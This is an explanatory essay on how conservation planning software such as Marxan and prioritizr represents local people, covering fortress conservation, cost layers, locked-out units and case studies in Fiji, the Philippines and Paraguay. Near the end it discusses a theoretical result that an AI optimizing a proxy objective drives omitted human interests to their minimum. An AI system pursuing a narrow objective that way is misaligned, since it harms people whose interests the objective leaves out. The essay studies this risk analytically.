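# How conservation planning software treats local people, and what that teaches about AI that allocates land and water

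## Conservation planning software and fortress conservation

Conservation planning software helps governments and conservation organisations decide which places to protect. A planner divides a region into parcels, loads maps of species, habitats and costs, and sets goals. The program then looks for a group of parcels that meets the goals at low cost. Such software is used in systematic conservation planning, the broader practice of choosing places to conserve using explicit goals, data and selection rules.

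Many of the places that a conservation plan can select are inhabited. Conservation has a long record of removing the people who live in such places, or barring them from land and water they use, which critics call fortress conservation. How a program represents local people (Indigenous peoples and other communities who live in or depend on a place) is therefore a technical choice with this history behind it. Designers of AI systems that allocate land, water and other resources face the same choice.

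### Why planners stopped ranking sites one by one

Governments long created reserves one at a time, for fine scenery, in response to an urgent threat, or because a site was easy to set aside. As a result, Margules and Sarkar write in *Systematic Conservation Planning*, conservation areas all over the world hold a biased sample of nature, because they lie on land that is remote or useless for farming and therefore cheap.

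Scoring each site for its species and protecting the sites with the highest scores can lead to redundant choices, because the second site on the list may hold the same species as the first. Kukkala and Moilanen (2012), in *Core concepts of spatial prioritisation in systematic conservation planning*, trace this objection to a 1983 article by Kirkpatrick, who was choosing reserves for the endemic species of Tasmania. Suppose site A has ten species, site B has nine of the same ten, and site C has two that live in neither A nor B. A planner who works down the list buys A and then B, and the second purchase adds no species. A planner who recalculates after buying A finds that B would add no species and C would add two.

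That contribution, measured against what the plan already contains, is called complementarity. The simplest procedure starts with the site that has the most species, then repeatedly adds the site with the most species still missing from the plan until every species is included. Margules and Sarkar note that it often costs less to start with the site that has the rarest species. They also count at least four independent discoveries of the idea, two in Australia and one each in Britain and South Africa, before or around the time it was named in 1991.

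The complaint against the old reserves was thus that they wasted money and missed species. The complaint that they had displaced people was separate and came mostly from others, and complementarity does not address it.

Conservation planning has added people to its procedures. An influential scheme from 2000 had six stages, from collecting data on biodiversity to managing the finished reserves. A later version has eleven, and *Systematic conservation planning for nature recovery* (Baker, Gaston and colleagues, 2025) explains the expansion as a way to put more weight on social and economic matters. In the longer scheme, planners identify and involve stakeholders at the second stage and collect socio-economic data at the fifth. The software is usually used most at the ninth, when planners select new areas. A community can therefore take part in the meetings and still be missing from the maps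 that go into the program.

### What the programs take in and put out

The software relies mainly on four inputs. The first is a division of the region into planning units, such as grid squares, hexagons or watersheds, which the program can select or leave out. The second is a set of maps of the features, meaning the species, habitats or other things the plan is meant to conserve. The third is a target for each feature, such as 30% of every habitat type. The fourth is a cost layer, which assigns a cost to each planning unit so that the program can try to keep the total cost of the selected units low.

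The search is hard because each added planning unit doubles the number of possible selections. A region of only 100 units allows 2<sup>100</sup> selections, roughly 1.3 × 10<sup>30</sup>, and no computer can check them all.

Marxan is the most widely used program. It grew out of Ian Ball's doctoral thesis at the University of Adelaide, and its developers reworked an earlier version for the rezoning of Australia's Great Barrier Reef in 2003–2004. According to the project's page, Marxan has more than 1,300 users in over 100 countries. The program uses simulated annealing, a search method that makes random changes to a plan and accepts some bad ones early on so that it does not get stuck on a mediocre plan. It runs many times and produces several good plans, with a count of how often each planning unit appeared in them.

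Zonation instead ranks every location in the landscape by its importance for keeping biodiversity, so a planner can read off the top 10% or 30%. prioritizr, a package for the statistics language R, uses exact mathematical methods. In R Documentation's *prioritizr*, its developers promise optimal solutions and report finding much cheaper ones than Marxan's in much less time. "Optimal" here means the best answer to the problem as the planner posed it, so if a village is missing from the inputs, the solution will not account for it.

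A newer program, CAPTAIN, uses reinforcement learning, which trains a program by trial and error to earn a numerical reward. *Advances in systematic conservation planning to meet global biodiversity goals* (Giakoumi, Richardson and colleagues) lists it beside the older tools.

*Marxan User Manual* (Serra-Sogas, Kockel and colleagues, 2020) gives a practical reason for including a cost layer: governments are more likely to carry out a plan that is cheaper or disrupts fewer people. This is sensible advice, but it treats people as important because they can obstruct a plan. It offers much less to a community that would lose a great deal and could not obstruct it.

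### Fortress conservation

Lomax, Dilke and Kenrick (2025), in *It is the way we live that conserves*, use "fortress conservation" to mean the forcible eviction or exclusion of Indigenous and other communities when governments create and manage protected areas. Their briefing for the Forest Peoples Programme, which campaigns for forest peoples' land rights, traces the model to Yellowstone National Park, founded by the United States in the 1870s. People have been present in the Yellowstone area for at least 11,000 years, and the Shoshone, Niimíipu (Nez Perce), Apsáalooke (Crow) and other peoples had lived there for thousands of years before the park was founded. The park nonetheless became the pattern for an idea of wilderness as land without inhabitants. Congress later wrote that idea into the Wilderness Act of 1964, which describes a place "where man himself is a visitor who does not remain".

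Keeping people out took force. In the advocacy essay *United Nations to Conservationists*, Gardner points out that the US Army was at Yellowstone from 1886 to 1918, partly to keep out the land's earlier inhabitants. Lomax and colleagues write that colonial rule spread the model to other continents, and they consider it still prevalent.

"Evicted or excluded" covers both physical displacement, in which people lose their homes, and economic displacement, in which they keep their homes but lose access to land, water or wildlife they depend on. A family whose house lies outside a new park may lose its grazing, firewood and fishing on the day the boundary takes effect, and neither a map of houses nor a count of evictions will show that loss.

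Both injuries depend on tenure, which means who holds which rights to land or water, by statute or custom. Customary rights often differ from those on record. Nearly 70% of Tanzania is village land, according to Lomax and colleagues, and the law there recognises customary rights whether or not they are registered. Brazil's constitution recognises Indigenous peoples' use and possession of their lands but leaves ownership with the state. A planner who took tenure from a land registry could therefore record much occupied land as belonging to the government or to nobody.

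Free, prior and informed consent is agreement that people give without pressure, before the decision, with the relevant facts. It goes further than consultation, because a project can go ahead even if the people consulted object. It also covers a conservation area's rules as well as its boundary. In Guyana the Wai Wai own the Konashen conservation area, yet they have complained that outside conservation groups wrote its rules without a proper consent process. Lomax and colleagues conclude that imposed rules can take away much of the value of ownership.

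### What the 30×30 target requires

Countries now face these older disputes under a deadline. In December 2022 the parties to the Convention on Biological Diversity adopted the Kunming-Montreal Global Biodiversity Framework. Its Target 3, known as 30×30, is to conserve at least 30% of land and sea by 2030. The target also calls for "ecologically representative, well-connected and equitably governed systems of protected areas" and other conserved areas, "recognizing indigenous and traditional territories where applicable". Its last clause requires "recognizing and respecting the rights of indigenous peoples and local communities", including rights "over their traditional territories".

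The Convention on Biological Diversity's *Consolidated guidance notes for the targets of the Kunming-Montreal Biodiversity Framework* (2024) explain what "equitably governed" means. The people concerned must be able to participate fully in setting up, managing and governing the areas, and they must share the burdens and benefits fairly. Equitable governance also includes transparent procedures and access to justice when conflicts arise. Decisions about Indigenous and traditional territories require free, prior and informed consent.

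Countries can meet the target through ordinary protected areas, through other places whose management brings lasting benefits for biodiversity, or through Indigenous and traditional territories. The practical effect of the rights clause is uncertain. Transformative Pathways' *Securing Success for Conservation and Rights* (2025) reports that in many countries conservation still centres on state-run protected areas, and that many Indigenous peoples remain wary of these areas.

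Some parts of this target are much easier to put into software than others. A program can use "at least 30 per cent" directly as a number. "Representative" and "well-connected" need more work, but planners have measures for both. "Equitably governed" describes how people reach and enforce decisions, which no map of planning units shows. Giakoumi and colleagues list comprehensiveness, adequacy, representativeness, efficiency and connectivity as the principles the tools are meant to serve. The list doesn't include rights, and people affected by a plan come under efficiency, which the same review defines partly as keeping opportunity costs and harm to stakeholders low.

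### Left out, priced or protected

A program can treat local people in three ways, and the difference lies in the inputs that the planner prepares.

Planning software leaves people out when nothing in the model represents them. Serra-Sogas and colleagues teach beginners with a small example in which every planning unit covers one square kilometre and costs 1, because cost equals area. That is reasonable for explaining the arithmetic, but on a real map with the same cost layer, a square with two hundred households and an empty square beside it would both cost 1, and nothing would lead the program to select the empty one over the other.

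People are **priced** when the software counts their losses as a cost that other things can outweigh. The usual measure is opportunity cost, the income or use that people give up when a government protects a place. Suppose two squares contain the same rare orchid, and farmers earn $40,000 a year from one and $5,000 from the other. The program selects the $5,000 square. But if the orchid grows only in the $40,000 square, and the target requires it, the program selects that square and adds the farmers' loss to the total cost. Giakoumi and colleagues include lost livelihoods, and even lost cultural or spiritual value, among the costs that a planner may enter. Including these losses makes the cost more complete, but other things can still outweigh it.

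Planners can protect people by setting limits in the model that the plan may not cross. For example, they might mark the territory of a community that has not consented as unavailable, so that the program must meet its targets elsewhere. If it cannot, the conflict is visible, and someone has to decide whether to lower the targets or go back to the community.

Planners using Marxan commonly list spiritual sites and fishing areas as features, alongside species. Setting a target for spiritual sites makes the program put those sites inside the reserve. That may save them from a mine, but if the reserve's rules keep visitors out, the people who worship there still lose access to them.

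A single plan can put a price on farmland, treat a titled territory as off limits and leave out a herders' seasonal route because nobody had mapped it. So it would be wrong to label a whole program as one that either prices people or protects them.

### Software proposes, governments decide

None of this shows that software has displaced anyone. Serra-Sogas and colleagues insist that Marxan supports decisions but does not make them. Margules and Sarkar say that planning tools help local experts find good policy options, "not formulate policy on their behalf". Before a program's output can lead to anyone's removal, a government must adopt a boundary, a law must set the rules inside it, and guards or police must usually enforce them.

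Many of the best-known removals came before any program that could have recommended them. The Army had left Yellowstone 65 years before Kirkpatrick's article on Tasmania, and Ball's thesis dates from 2000. For later removals, the date alone is little evidence that software was involved. Kenya's government evicted the Ogiek of Mount Elgon in 2000. According to Lomax and colleagues, who mention no software, it did so after a regional office of the International Union for Conservation of Nature had advised turning the area into a game reserve. To blame a program for a removal, one would need documents that connect its output to the official decision and that decision to the removal.

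Still, software that "only supports decisions" can influence them. If a minister receives three alternative maps and all of them include the same valley, the minister has less choice than the number of maps suggests. Marxan's developers say that it "underpinned" the rezoning of the Great Barrier Reef. If that counts as influence, the software can also have influenced decisions with unwelcome results, and the standard of proof should be the same for both.

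### What different kinds of evidence can show

Each kind of evidence covers only part of how an input map ends up affecting a household. Formal analysis of the optimization can establish what a given treatment guarantees on every possible map, for instance whether a large enough gain for species can always override a cost. Computational experiments rerun a program with different cost data or a different objective. They measure how far the selected places shift and who would bear the losses, but not what happens once a plan is carried out. Reviews of published plans show how often planners include social data, and in what form.

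Evidence of what happened to actual people has to come from other sources. Court judgments and case records can document who lost homes or access, under whose authority and with what remedy, although the cases that reach a court or a researcher are not a random sample. Histories of plans that governments carried out can show what happened to a program's output after ministers, fishers and landowners argued over it. Statistical studies estimate average effects on welfare by comparing people near protected areas with similar people elsewhere, but an average can look harmless even when one village inside the boundary has lost everything.

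Researchers can use population maps to estimate how many people live in the places that a global plan would select. These estimates measure exposure to a future decision that no government may ever make. Simulations of AI planners can test what a trained program does with a given reward, and whether it behaves differently once the reward or the limits include people. The results apply to the real world only to the extent that the simulation resembles it.

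## How the optimization represents people

A planning program compares plans by arithmetic, so people can affect its choice only through the numbers and rules a planner enters. This is easy to see in Marxan, which scores each plan with a short sum that a reader can check by hand.

### Marxan's score

Let x<sub>i</sub> equal 1 if a plan selects planning unit i, and 0 if it leaves that unit out. Marxan looks for the plan with the lowest score, which Serra-Sogas and colleagues write in essentially this form:

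Σ<sub>i</sub> c<sub>i</sub>x<sub>i</sub> + b Σ<sub>i</sub>Σ<sub>h</sub> x<sub>i</sub>(1 − x<sub>h</sub>)v<sub>ih</sub> + Σ<sub>j</sub> p<sub>j</sub>R<sub>j</sub>(s<sub>j</sub>/T<sub>j</sub>)

The first term is the total cost of the selected units, where c<sub>i</sub> is the cost of unit i in the cost layer.

The second term measures the reserve's edge. v<sub>ih</sub> is usually the length of the border between units i and h, and it counts only when one of them is in the plan and the other is out. The planner sets b, the boundary length modifier. At zero, the reserve's shape doesn't affect the score. At a high value, compact reserves score better even if they cost more.

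The third term penalises missed targets, and a feature that meets its target adds nothing to it. For each feature j that falls short, s<sub>j</sub> is the missing amount, T<sub>j</sub> is the target, and R<sub>j</sub> is a rough estimate of the cost of meeting that target from nothing. The planner sets the feature penalty factor, p<sub>j</sub>, which controls how heavily a miss counts.

The manual gives a small example in which each unit adds 1 to a plan's score, each stretch of exposed border adds 1, and a missing species adds 10. A plan with three units and every species scores 3 + 8 = 11. A plan with two units that misses a species scores 2 + 6 + 10 = 18. Another pair of units holds all the species and scores 2 + 6 = 8, which makes it the best of the three plans because lower scores are better.

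The boundary term can bring a village's land into a reserve even if no rare species lives there. Suppose a plan has selected all four neighbours of a square unit, and each border has length 1. Adding that unit removes four exposed borders, so the score falls whenever the unit costs less than 4b. A planner who wants a compact reserve can therefore include an inhabited square just because it fills a gap.

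Marxan also allows a plan to miss a target, but adds a penalty to its score. Serra-Sogas and colleagues describe a feature with a target of 10 and four units that contain it. The units cost $2, $4, $5 and $8 and contain amounts of 3, 5, 5 and 6. Marxan estimates the full penalty by adding up the costs of the best-value units until they reach the target, which comes to $11. Suppose the plan already includes the first and last units, which together contain 9. The shortfall is one tenth of the target, so the penalty is $1.10, while the cheapest remaining unit costs $4. With a penalty factor of 1, the plan that misses the target scores better. With a factor of 4, the penalty rises to $4.40 and the plan that meets the target scores better. Planners are expected to adjust the factors until the plans meet their targets. If a target represents a community's fishing ground and its factor is too low,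 Marxan can favor a plan that misses it.

An optional fourth term discourages plans that cost more than a chosen ceiling. It multiplies the overspend by Ae<sup>kt</sup> − A, where t runs from 0 at the start of the search to 1 at the end and the planner chooses A and k. The penalty starts at zero and becomes large later, so the search can pass through expensive plans on its way to cheaper ones.

### Searching for the best plan

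In simulated annealing, Marxan picks a planning unit at random and calculates how the score would change if it added that unit to the plan, or removed it if it was already included. It makes any switch that improves the score. In the standard form of the method, it also makes a switch that worsens the score by Δ with probability e<sup>−Δ/T</sup>, where T is called the temperature. Under this rule, a switch that worsens the score by 10 is accepted about 90% of the time at a temperature of 100, and less than 1% of the time at a temperature of 2. The temperature falls during the run, so the search ranges widely at first and then settles. Serra-Sogas and colleagues recommend a final pass that accepts only improvements.

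Annealing gives no guarantee that the final plan is the best one. prioritizr can offer one because it poses the problem as an integer program:

minimize Σ<sub>i</sub> c<sub>i</sub>x<sub>i</sub> subject to Σ<sub>i</sub> r<sub>ij</sub>x<sub>i</sub> ≥ T<sub>j</sub> for every feature j, with every x<sub>i</sub> equal to 0 or 1

Here r<sub>ij</sub> is the amount of feature j in unit i. A plan that misses a target is now ruled out, however much money it would save. prioritizr's *Package overview* distinguishes constraints, which rule plans out, from penalties, which are added to the objective and traded off against its other terms. *Mapping the planet's critical areas for biodiversity and nature's contributions to people* applied the same formulation to more than 20 million planning units and 26,709 species.

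*Exact integer linear programming solvers outperform simulated annealing for solving conservation planning problems* (Schuster, Hanson and colleagues, 2020) compared exact solvers with Marxan, which uses simulated annealing, on plans for 72 bird species in the Pacific Northwest, with assessed land values as the cost. The exact solvers' plans were between 0.8% and 52.5% cheaper than those from calibrated Marxan runs, with a median saving of 12.6%. That helps a conservation agency with a small budget. But if the costs don't account for people and the cheapest land is inhabited, an exact solver will select that land more reliably than annealing does.

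Planners can also fix a budget, B, and have the program minimize the average shortfall across the targets, or cover as many features as it can, subject to Σ<sub>i</sub> c<sub>i</sub>x<sub>i</sub> ≤ B. Putting a price on people's losses protects them less under this approach. When the program minimizes cost, every dollar of loss counts against a plan, but under a fixed budget, a plan that uses $90,000 of a $100,000 allowance scores the same as one that uses $10,000 if both conserve the same features.

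Zonation works without targets. In its classic form, it starts with the whole landscape and repeatedly removes the cell whose loss would do the least harm to biodiversity, so the cells that remain longest rank highest. If the planner supplies a cost layer, the program divides that harm by the cell's cost, so expensive cells tend to be removed sooner. The ranking is practical but not guaranteed to be efficient. Albuquerque and Beier (2015), in *Rarity-Weighted Richness*, found that a score simple enough to calculate in a spreadsheet represented species more efficiently than Zonation, on average, across 11 datasets.

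### Where people can enter

The optimization can leave people out entirely. *Optimizing the conservation of migratory species over their full annual cycle* describes its aim as serving biodiversity at the least cost to society, but it measures cost by area. *Comprehensive and representative conservation planning for biodiversity of ice-free Antarctica* also limits its plans by area, with a budget of 17% of the planning units, but Antarctica has no local people to leave out.

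The optimization usually represents people in its cost layer. Marxan accepts only one cost for each planning unit, so a planner with two kinds of loss must either run the program separately for each or combine them. Serra-Sogas and colleagues suggest a weighted average for costs measured in the same unit, and warn that combining money with a social measure requires arbitrary weights. A planner who puts land prices and households into one layer sets an exchange rate between them, even if the report on the plan doesn't mention it.

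Prioritizr's guide lists human population density among the possible substitutes for missing cost data. Using it steers a plan away from towns and towards thinly settled land, where herders and hunters are likely to be. The choice of cost measure matters a great deal because costs vary from place to place much more than biodiversity does, and the more variable data drive the selection (Adams 2024, *Costs in conservation*).

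**Locked-out units** are units that the planner has marked as unavailable. This fixes x<sub>i</sub> at 0, so the software cannot select the unit even if doing so would improve the overall solution. In Marxan, the planner sets the unit's status to 3 in the planning unit file. A planner can also use a second map to set a limit on the total, for instance by requiring that the selected units contain no more than 100 households.

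Ordinary Marxan either reserves a place or doesn't, and a target pulls a feature into the reserve, so targets for continued use need more choices. *Marxan with Zones* introduced an extended program that assigns each unit to exactly one of several zones, each with its own costs and rules. The variable becomes x<sub>ik</sub>, which is 1 if unit i goes into zone k and 0 otherwise. Marxan's guidance on zone targets gives the example of keeping a certain share of fishing sites in a multi-use zone.

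*Incorporating Conservation Zone Effectiveness for Protecting Biodiversity in Marine Planning* (Makino, Klein and colleagues, 2013) applied the program to the traditional fishing grounds of four provinces in Fiji. It used three zones: closed to all extraction, partly protected with periodic harvests, and open. The target was to protect 30% of each habitat, and partly protected areas counted only partly toward it. Local experts scored the effectiveness of partial protection for fringing reef at 0.39 on average, so about 2.6 square kilometres of partly protected reef counted as much as one square kilometre of closed reef.

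Makino and colleagues treated fishing only as a cost in most of their scenarios. In the last scenario, they also gave each of 27 fishing grounds its own target in the open zone, and raised those targets together until they could no longer meet every habitat target. Between 84% and 88% of each ground could stay open.

**Limits on each group's loss** apply the same logic at a finer scale. For *Addressing distribution equity in spatial conservation prioritization for small-scale fisheries* (2020), Kockel, Ban and colleagues held mapping workshops with fishers from 79 communities around Sogod Bay in the Philippines. They treated each community's use of each fishing method as a separate feature, more than 860 in all, and found that each could keep at least 75% of its area while reserves covered 20% of each habitat. A single total for the bay could have hidden heavy losses in one village.

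The assurance covers only the groups entered in the model. When Kockel and colleagues kept the 75% rule but included only the five most common fishing methods, one community would have lost 93% of its pot-trap sites under a plan that still met every target in the model.

### An example with six parcels

The effect of these choices is easiest to see in a problem small enough to solve by hand. Suppose a region has six equal parcels, any three of which together meet the conservation target.

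| Parcel | Market cost (thousands of dollars) | Households |
|---|---:|---:|
| A | 90 | 2 |
| B | 80 | 2 |
| C | 50 | 10 |
| D | 20 | 60 |
| E | 15 | 80 |
| F | 0 | 40 |

The best plan depends on what the planner enters.

| Rule | Plan | Market cost (thousands of dollars) | Households |
|---|---|---:|---:|
| Lowest market cost | D, E, F | 35 | 180 |
| Fewest households | A, B, C | 220 | 14 |
| Lowest market cost, with E and F locked out after refusing consent | B, C, D | 150 | 72 |
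| Market cost plus $1,000 per household | C, D, F | 70 | 110 |
| Market cost plus $1,050 per household | B, C, F | 130 | 52 |

The first plan takes in 180 of the region's 194 households, the most that any three parcels contain, because the example assigns low costs to crowded land. Real maps can look like this, since cheap land is often poor people's land. Land without a registered title may sell for little or have no market price, and parcel F, with its cost of zero, could be state land that forty families have farmed for generations.

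Measuring opportunity cost in money can understate the harm to poor people, because a family that loses its entire income of $600 a year counts for less than a ranch that loses $1,000 of its $100,000. Adams discusses a reserve expansion in Paraguay where the cheapest plan put a large share of the cost on subsistence smallholders. One case doesn't show how common this is, and elsewhere the cheapest land may be nearly empty.

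Adding a price for each household improves the plan, but other costs can outweigh it. At $1,000 per household, F costs $40,000 and is still the cheapest parcel. The program selects F until the price passes about $2,368 per household, when F's 40 households cost more than A's $90,000 plus its two households.

The two prices in the table differ by 5%. At $1,000 per household, D costs $80,000 and B costs $82,000, so D is in the plan. At $1,050, D costs $83,000 and B costs $82,100, so B replaces it. The switch comes at about $1,034, and the reserve contains sixty families below that price and two above it. A survey probably could not estimate what a home or a pasture is worth to its users to within 5%, so a planner who uses such a price should run the program over a wide range of prices and publish those at which different people lose out. Here they are roughly $500, $1,034 and $2,368.

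A small change in a cap can also change the plan substantially. If the planner allows at most 100 households, the cheapest plan is B, C and F, for $130,000. If the limit is 102, the cheapest plan is B, D and F, for $100,000, which brings D's sixty households back into the plan. No price per household produces that second plan, so a cap is not equivalent to a price, even when both use the same household count.

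All of this assumes that the count is right. Suppose F's forty households are herders who were away when the survey team came, so the map shows zero. The plan with the fewest recorded households is then A, B and F. It counts as 4 households but affects 44, and raising the penalty per household would not remove F, because its recorded count is zero. The programs' defaults also treat missing data as zero. Marxan treats a feature as absent from any unit for which the planner has entered no amount. In the version with zones, according to Marxan's *How can costs get allocated to different zones?*, a cost that the planner has not assigned to a zone gets a weight of zero there. These defaults are sensible for software, but they make an unmapped grazing route indistinguishable from unused land.

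The consent plan (B, C and D) costs more and takes in more households than the plan of B, C and F, so the program would not choose it at any price per household. Its only advantage is that it leaves out F, whose people refused. A household count doesn't record refusal, so a planner who wants refusal to matter has to enter it as a separate rule.

### A planner's limit and a resident's right

Locking out E and F keeps them out of the plan but gives the families there no right they could enforce against a government. The lock is a number in a file, and the planner can change it and run the program again. Serra-Sogas and colleagues advise running Marxan first with no units locked in or out, to get an unbiased result for comparison. This is good analytical practice, but it also shows how much respecting the families' refusal adds to the plan's cost. In the example, the market cost rises from $35,000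 to $150,000, and an official who sees the $115,000 difference may ask the planner to remove the lock. If the families held such a right, the official would have to obtain their agreement or defend the decision before a court or a customary authority.

The level of a limit also depends on whether planners set the conservation target or people's access first. Makino and colleagues fixed the habitat targets and raised the fishing targets only as far as those allowed, and Kockel and colleagues arrived at 75% in a similar way. In Fiji, a government commission had already demarcated the traditional grounds, and Indigenous Fijians held customary access to them. A program's finding that 84% could remain open did not reduce that access. To treat it as a right, planners would start with what residents are entitled to keep and adjust the conservation target if necessary.

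People also give or refuse free, prior and informed consent to a particular proposal, but a lock excludes the parcel from every proposal. The people of E might refuse a reserve that bars them and accept one that lets them graze cattle and helps them keep loggers out. A lock would rule out both reserves. An unlocked parcel doesn't mean that its residents have agreed, either. B and C were not in the cheapest plan, so their residents may never have heard of the project before the refusals at E and F brought those parcels into it. Each new run can select different parcels and so change who needs to be asked.

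If D refuses as well, only A, B and C remain. If C then refuses, fewer than three parcels remain, so the integer program has no solution. Marxan would still return a plan, but with a penalty for missing the target.

### What follows from leaving something out

The six parcels are a single invented map, so they can't show what happens in general when an objective omits something people value. In *Consequences of Misaligned AI*, Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell (2021) prove a general result about such omissions for an idealised machine, and reserve selection is a useful test of how widely that result applies.

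In the model, a human cares about several attributes of the world and always prefers more of each. Resources are limited, and increasing any attribute always uses some of them up. Each attribute can take any value at or above a minimum. The human gives the machine a proxy, an objective that rewards only some of the attributes, and the machine pursues it for as long as it can.

Their first theorem is that if the world settles into a final state, every omitted attribute will be at its floor. If an omitted attribute were still above its floor, the machine could lower it slightly, use the freed resources to raise an attribute that the proxy rewards, and get a higher score, so the world would not yet have settled.

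The second theorem gives the condition under which a low floor on an omitted attribute leads to disaster. For any level of human welfare, however bad, a low enough floor means that complete optimization of the proxy brings the human down to that level or below it. This holds for every proxy of this kind exactly when the set of feasible states above any given level of welfare is compact, meaning closed and bounded. Loosely, pushing the world far enough in any direction must make it either impossible or undesirable. Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell illustrate the result with a system that recommends content and is rewarded for advertising revenue and engagement, but not for diversity or community well-being. As the system optimizes, overall welfare rises for a while and then falls.

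A reserve plan that leaves people out clearly meets the theorem's assumption about omission. If the cost layer includes households at too low a price, the theorem no longer applies because the objective includes them, but the plan may still be bad.

The other assumptions fit conservation planning less well. Attributes in the model vary continuously, but a planner selects or leaves whole parcels, so the small trade that the proof depends on may not be possible. The model also assumes that the machine always gains from more of what the proxy rewards. In Marxan, a plan gains nothing from exceeding a species' target, and each further parcel adds to the cost, which limits how much land the program selects. The loss is also limited, because a plan on a finite map cannot affect more people than the selected parcels support. That loss may be serious for them, but it is not the unlimited loss that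 the second theorem describes.

Most importantly, the model assumes that sparing an omitted attribute always uses resources that the proxy could have used. On a map of parcels, sparing people can add nothing to a plan's cost. If the six market costs stay the same but F and E have two households each, D has ten, and A, B and C have the remaining 180, the cheapest plan is still D, E and F, but it affects 14 households instead of 180. The planner leaves people out in both cases, but this did more harm in the original example because the cheap land there was also crowded.

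So the theorem explains why reserve selection that leaves people out can hurt them when their needs compete with the program's goals for land, money or water, but it does not show that harm must follow. A program that divides a river's flow comes closer to the theorem's assumptions, because flow is continuous and, when water is scarce, a listed farm could use any water left for an unlisted village. *Fragility of Value under Imperfect Alignment* (2026) reaches a compatible conclusion in a different model. However small the error allowed in a proxy, some proxy within that limit is catastrophic, but the one in the proof is contrived, and more natural proxies may do well.

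Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell model a single human who both writes the objective and suffers from what it leaves out, whereas in conservation planning an agency writes the objective and residents bear the losses. The software may do exactly what the agency wants while residents lose their land, so matching it more closely to the agency's wishes would not help them.

Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell show that if the machine must hold every omitted attribute at its present level, and the proxy values the rest correctly, then gains in the proxy are real gains. Remedies such as locked-out parcels and minimum fishing areas apply this idea to uses that someone has mapped. Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell acknowledge that it is much harder to hold constant the attributes nobody has listed.

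They also show that a human who keeps revising the proxy can steadily improve the outcome, if the machine wastes nothing and changes the world slowly enough for the human to respond. Land planning allows time for these revisions until a government acts. While the boundary is still a draft, planners can rerun the program many times, and residents can correct the maps before anyone has lost anything, if the planners show them the maps. Correcting the cost layer after the government has moved a household out will not return that household to its land.

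## Experiments that change the cost data and the objective

Planners can test how much their treatment of people affects the plan before a government draws any boundary. They keep the species maps and the targets fixed, change only the costs or the objective, and run the program again. Because Marxan's search is random, researchers run each version many times, often 100, before comparing the results.

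### Whose losses count in Mbaracayú

Expanding Paraguay's Mbaracayú Forest Biosphere Reserve would take income from subsistence smallholders, local ranches and multinational soybean producers. Adams, Pressey and Naidoo (2010), in *Opportunity costs*, split the cost of land there into the income that each group would give up. The program could then minimize either the total or the losses of a single group. Adams retells three of the runs, with losses in millions of dollars:

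| What the program minimizes | Smallholders | Ranchers | Soybean producers | Total |
|---|---:|---:|---:|---:|
| Total cost | 1.2 | 1.5 | 0.3 | 3.0 |
| Smallholders' losses | 0.3 | 4.1 | 1.3 | 5.7 |
| Soybean producers' losses | 3.7 (with ranchers) | (with smallholders) | 0.05 | 3.75 |

The ranchers' $4.1 million, the soybean producers' $0.3 million and the total of $3.75 million are calculated from the figures Adams gives.

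A conservation organisation that wants to buy land cheaply would normally minimize total cost. The resulting plan costs $3 million, and subsistence smallholders bear 40% of that. When the program minimizes only the smallholders' losses, those losses fall to $0.3 million, but the total cost nearly doubles. Adams thinks this second plan may be fairer, because groups better able to bear the costs bear more of them.

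The ranchers' losses complicate that judgment, because they rise by $2.6 million when the program spares smallholders, while the soybean producers' losses rise by only $1 million. In describing the plan that spares soybean producers, Adams counts smallholders and ranchers together as the local community. By that definition, local people lose $2.7 million under the cheapest plan, $3.7 million when the program spares soybean producers, and $4.4 million when it spares smallholders. The last plan may still be the best of the three, since $1,000 means more to a subsistence family than to a ranch, but rerunning the program can't settle that judgment about people's circumstances.

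The burden shifts because a cost layer that contains only smallholders' losses assigns no cost to land that no smallholder farms, so selecting more ranchland doesn't raise the plan's calculated cost. Adams and colleagues conclude that planning around one group's costs can unintentionally push the burden onto others. How poorly one group's costs represent the total depends partly on how much conservation land the plan needs and on whether different groups' costs are high in the same places.

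The three cost maps cover only farming and ranching, so they omit what a family would lose if it could no longer hunt or collect firewood in the forest. It is also unclear how much of the modeled loss would remain after the land was purchased. If an organisation paid a smallholder the full value of the lost income, the smallholder would be no poorer in money. But if the land is registered to somebody else, the payment would probably go to the registered owner, and the family farming it might get nothing.

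### Why costs often determine the map

Changing the cost layer shifted the Mbaracayú plan so much because costs vary more from place to place than the species data do. Suppose every parcel in a region contains between 80 and 120 hectares of the same habitat and costs between $1,000 and $100,000. Differences in habitat area can change the cost per hectare by a factor of 1.5, while differences in price can change it by a factor of 100. A program that selects for cheap habitat will therefore sort these parcels almost entirely by price.

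Naidoo and Ricketts (2006), in *Mapping the Economic Costs and Benefits of Conservation*, compared five benefits of forest in Paraguay, such as carbon storage and bushmeat, with the income that people would give up by conserving it. According to the Convention on Biological Diversity's summary, *Paraguay*, both the costs and the benefits varied widely even within a landscape of only about 3,000 square kilometres.

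Because costs have so much influence, errors in them can seriously harm a plan. A common error is to use county averages when the program is choosing among single farms. If the county average is $500 a hectare, the program treats a farm that would cost $900 a hectare and its $100 neighbour as equally expensive. Adams cites studies in which coarse cost data led to plans that cost more than expected. In other cases the program missed conservation targets because it avoided places that the data wrongly marked as expensive.

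Planners also substitute one kind of cost for another. Land prices are easier to find than the cost of managing a reserve, so many studies assume that the two rise together, which Adams says later work has disproved. Queensland's government made a related mistake in 2008, when it estimated that it could expand its reserves to 20 million hectares for $120 million, a figure that included buying land but not managing it. Adams reports a later calculation of at least $250 million under the government's own assumptions and as much as $2.9 billion under others. That error concerned the government's budget, but similarly poor figures for residents' losses could lead a planner to place a reserve at the wrong villages.

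Adams concludes that poor cost data can do more harm than leaving costs out. But Naidoo (2006) points out that minimizing only area assumes that all places cost the same to protect. A planner who doubts the cost data could run the program with and without them, and look most closely at any inhabited place that appears in only one of the two plans.

### Losses that disappear inside a group

The Mbaracayú study separated three groups, but a group's total can hide losses to some of its members. Kockel and colleagues tested this in Sogod Bay by requiring 75% of every listed fishing ground to stay open and varying how they drew up the list.

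They tested three lists. The full list had every near-shore method in every community, the short list had only the five most common methods, and a coarser list had every method but merged the communities' grounds by municipality. All three versions met their targets, so a planner looking only at the program's output would have seen no problem with any of them.

Kockel and colleagues then checked each plan against all 863 of the communities' separate fishing grounds. Under the plan built from municipal data, 42 grounds lost more than a quarter of their area, and four lost between 61% and 80%. To see how this can happen, suppose one village fishes over 18 square kilometres and its neighbour over 2. If a planner merges the grounds and requires 75% to stay open, the program may close 5 of the 20 square kilometres, including the neighbour's entire ground.

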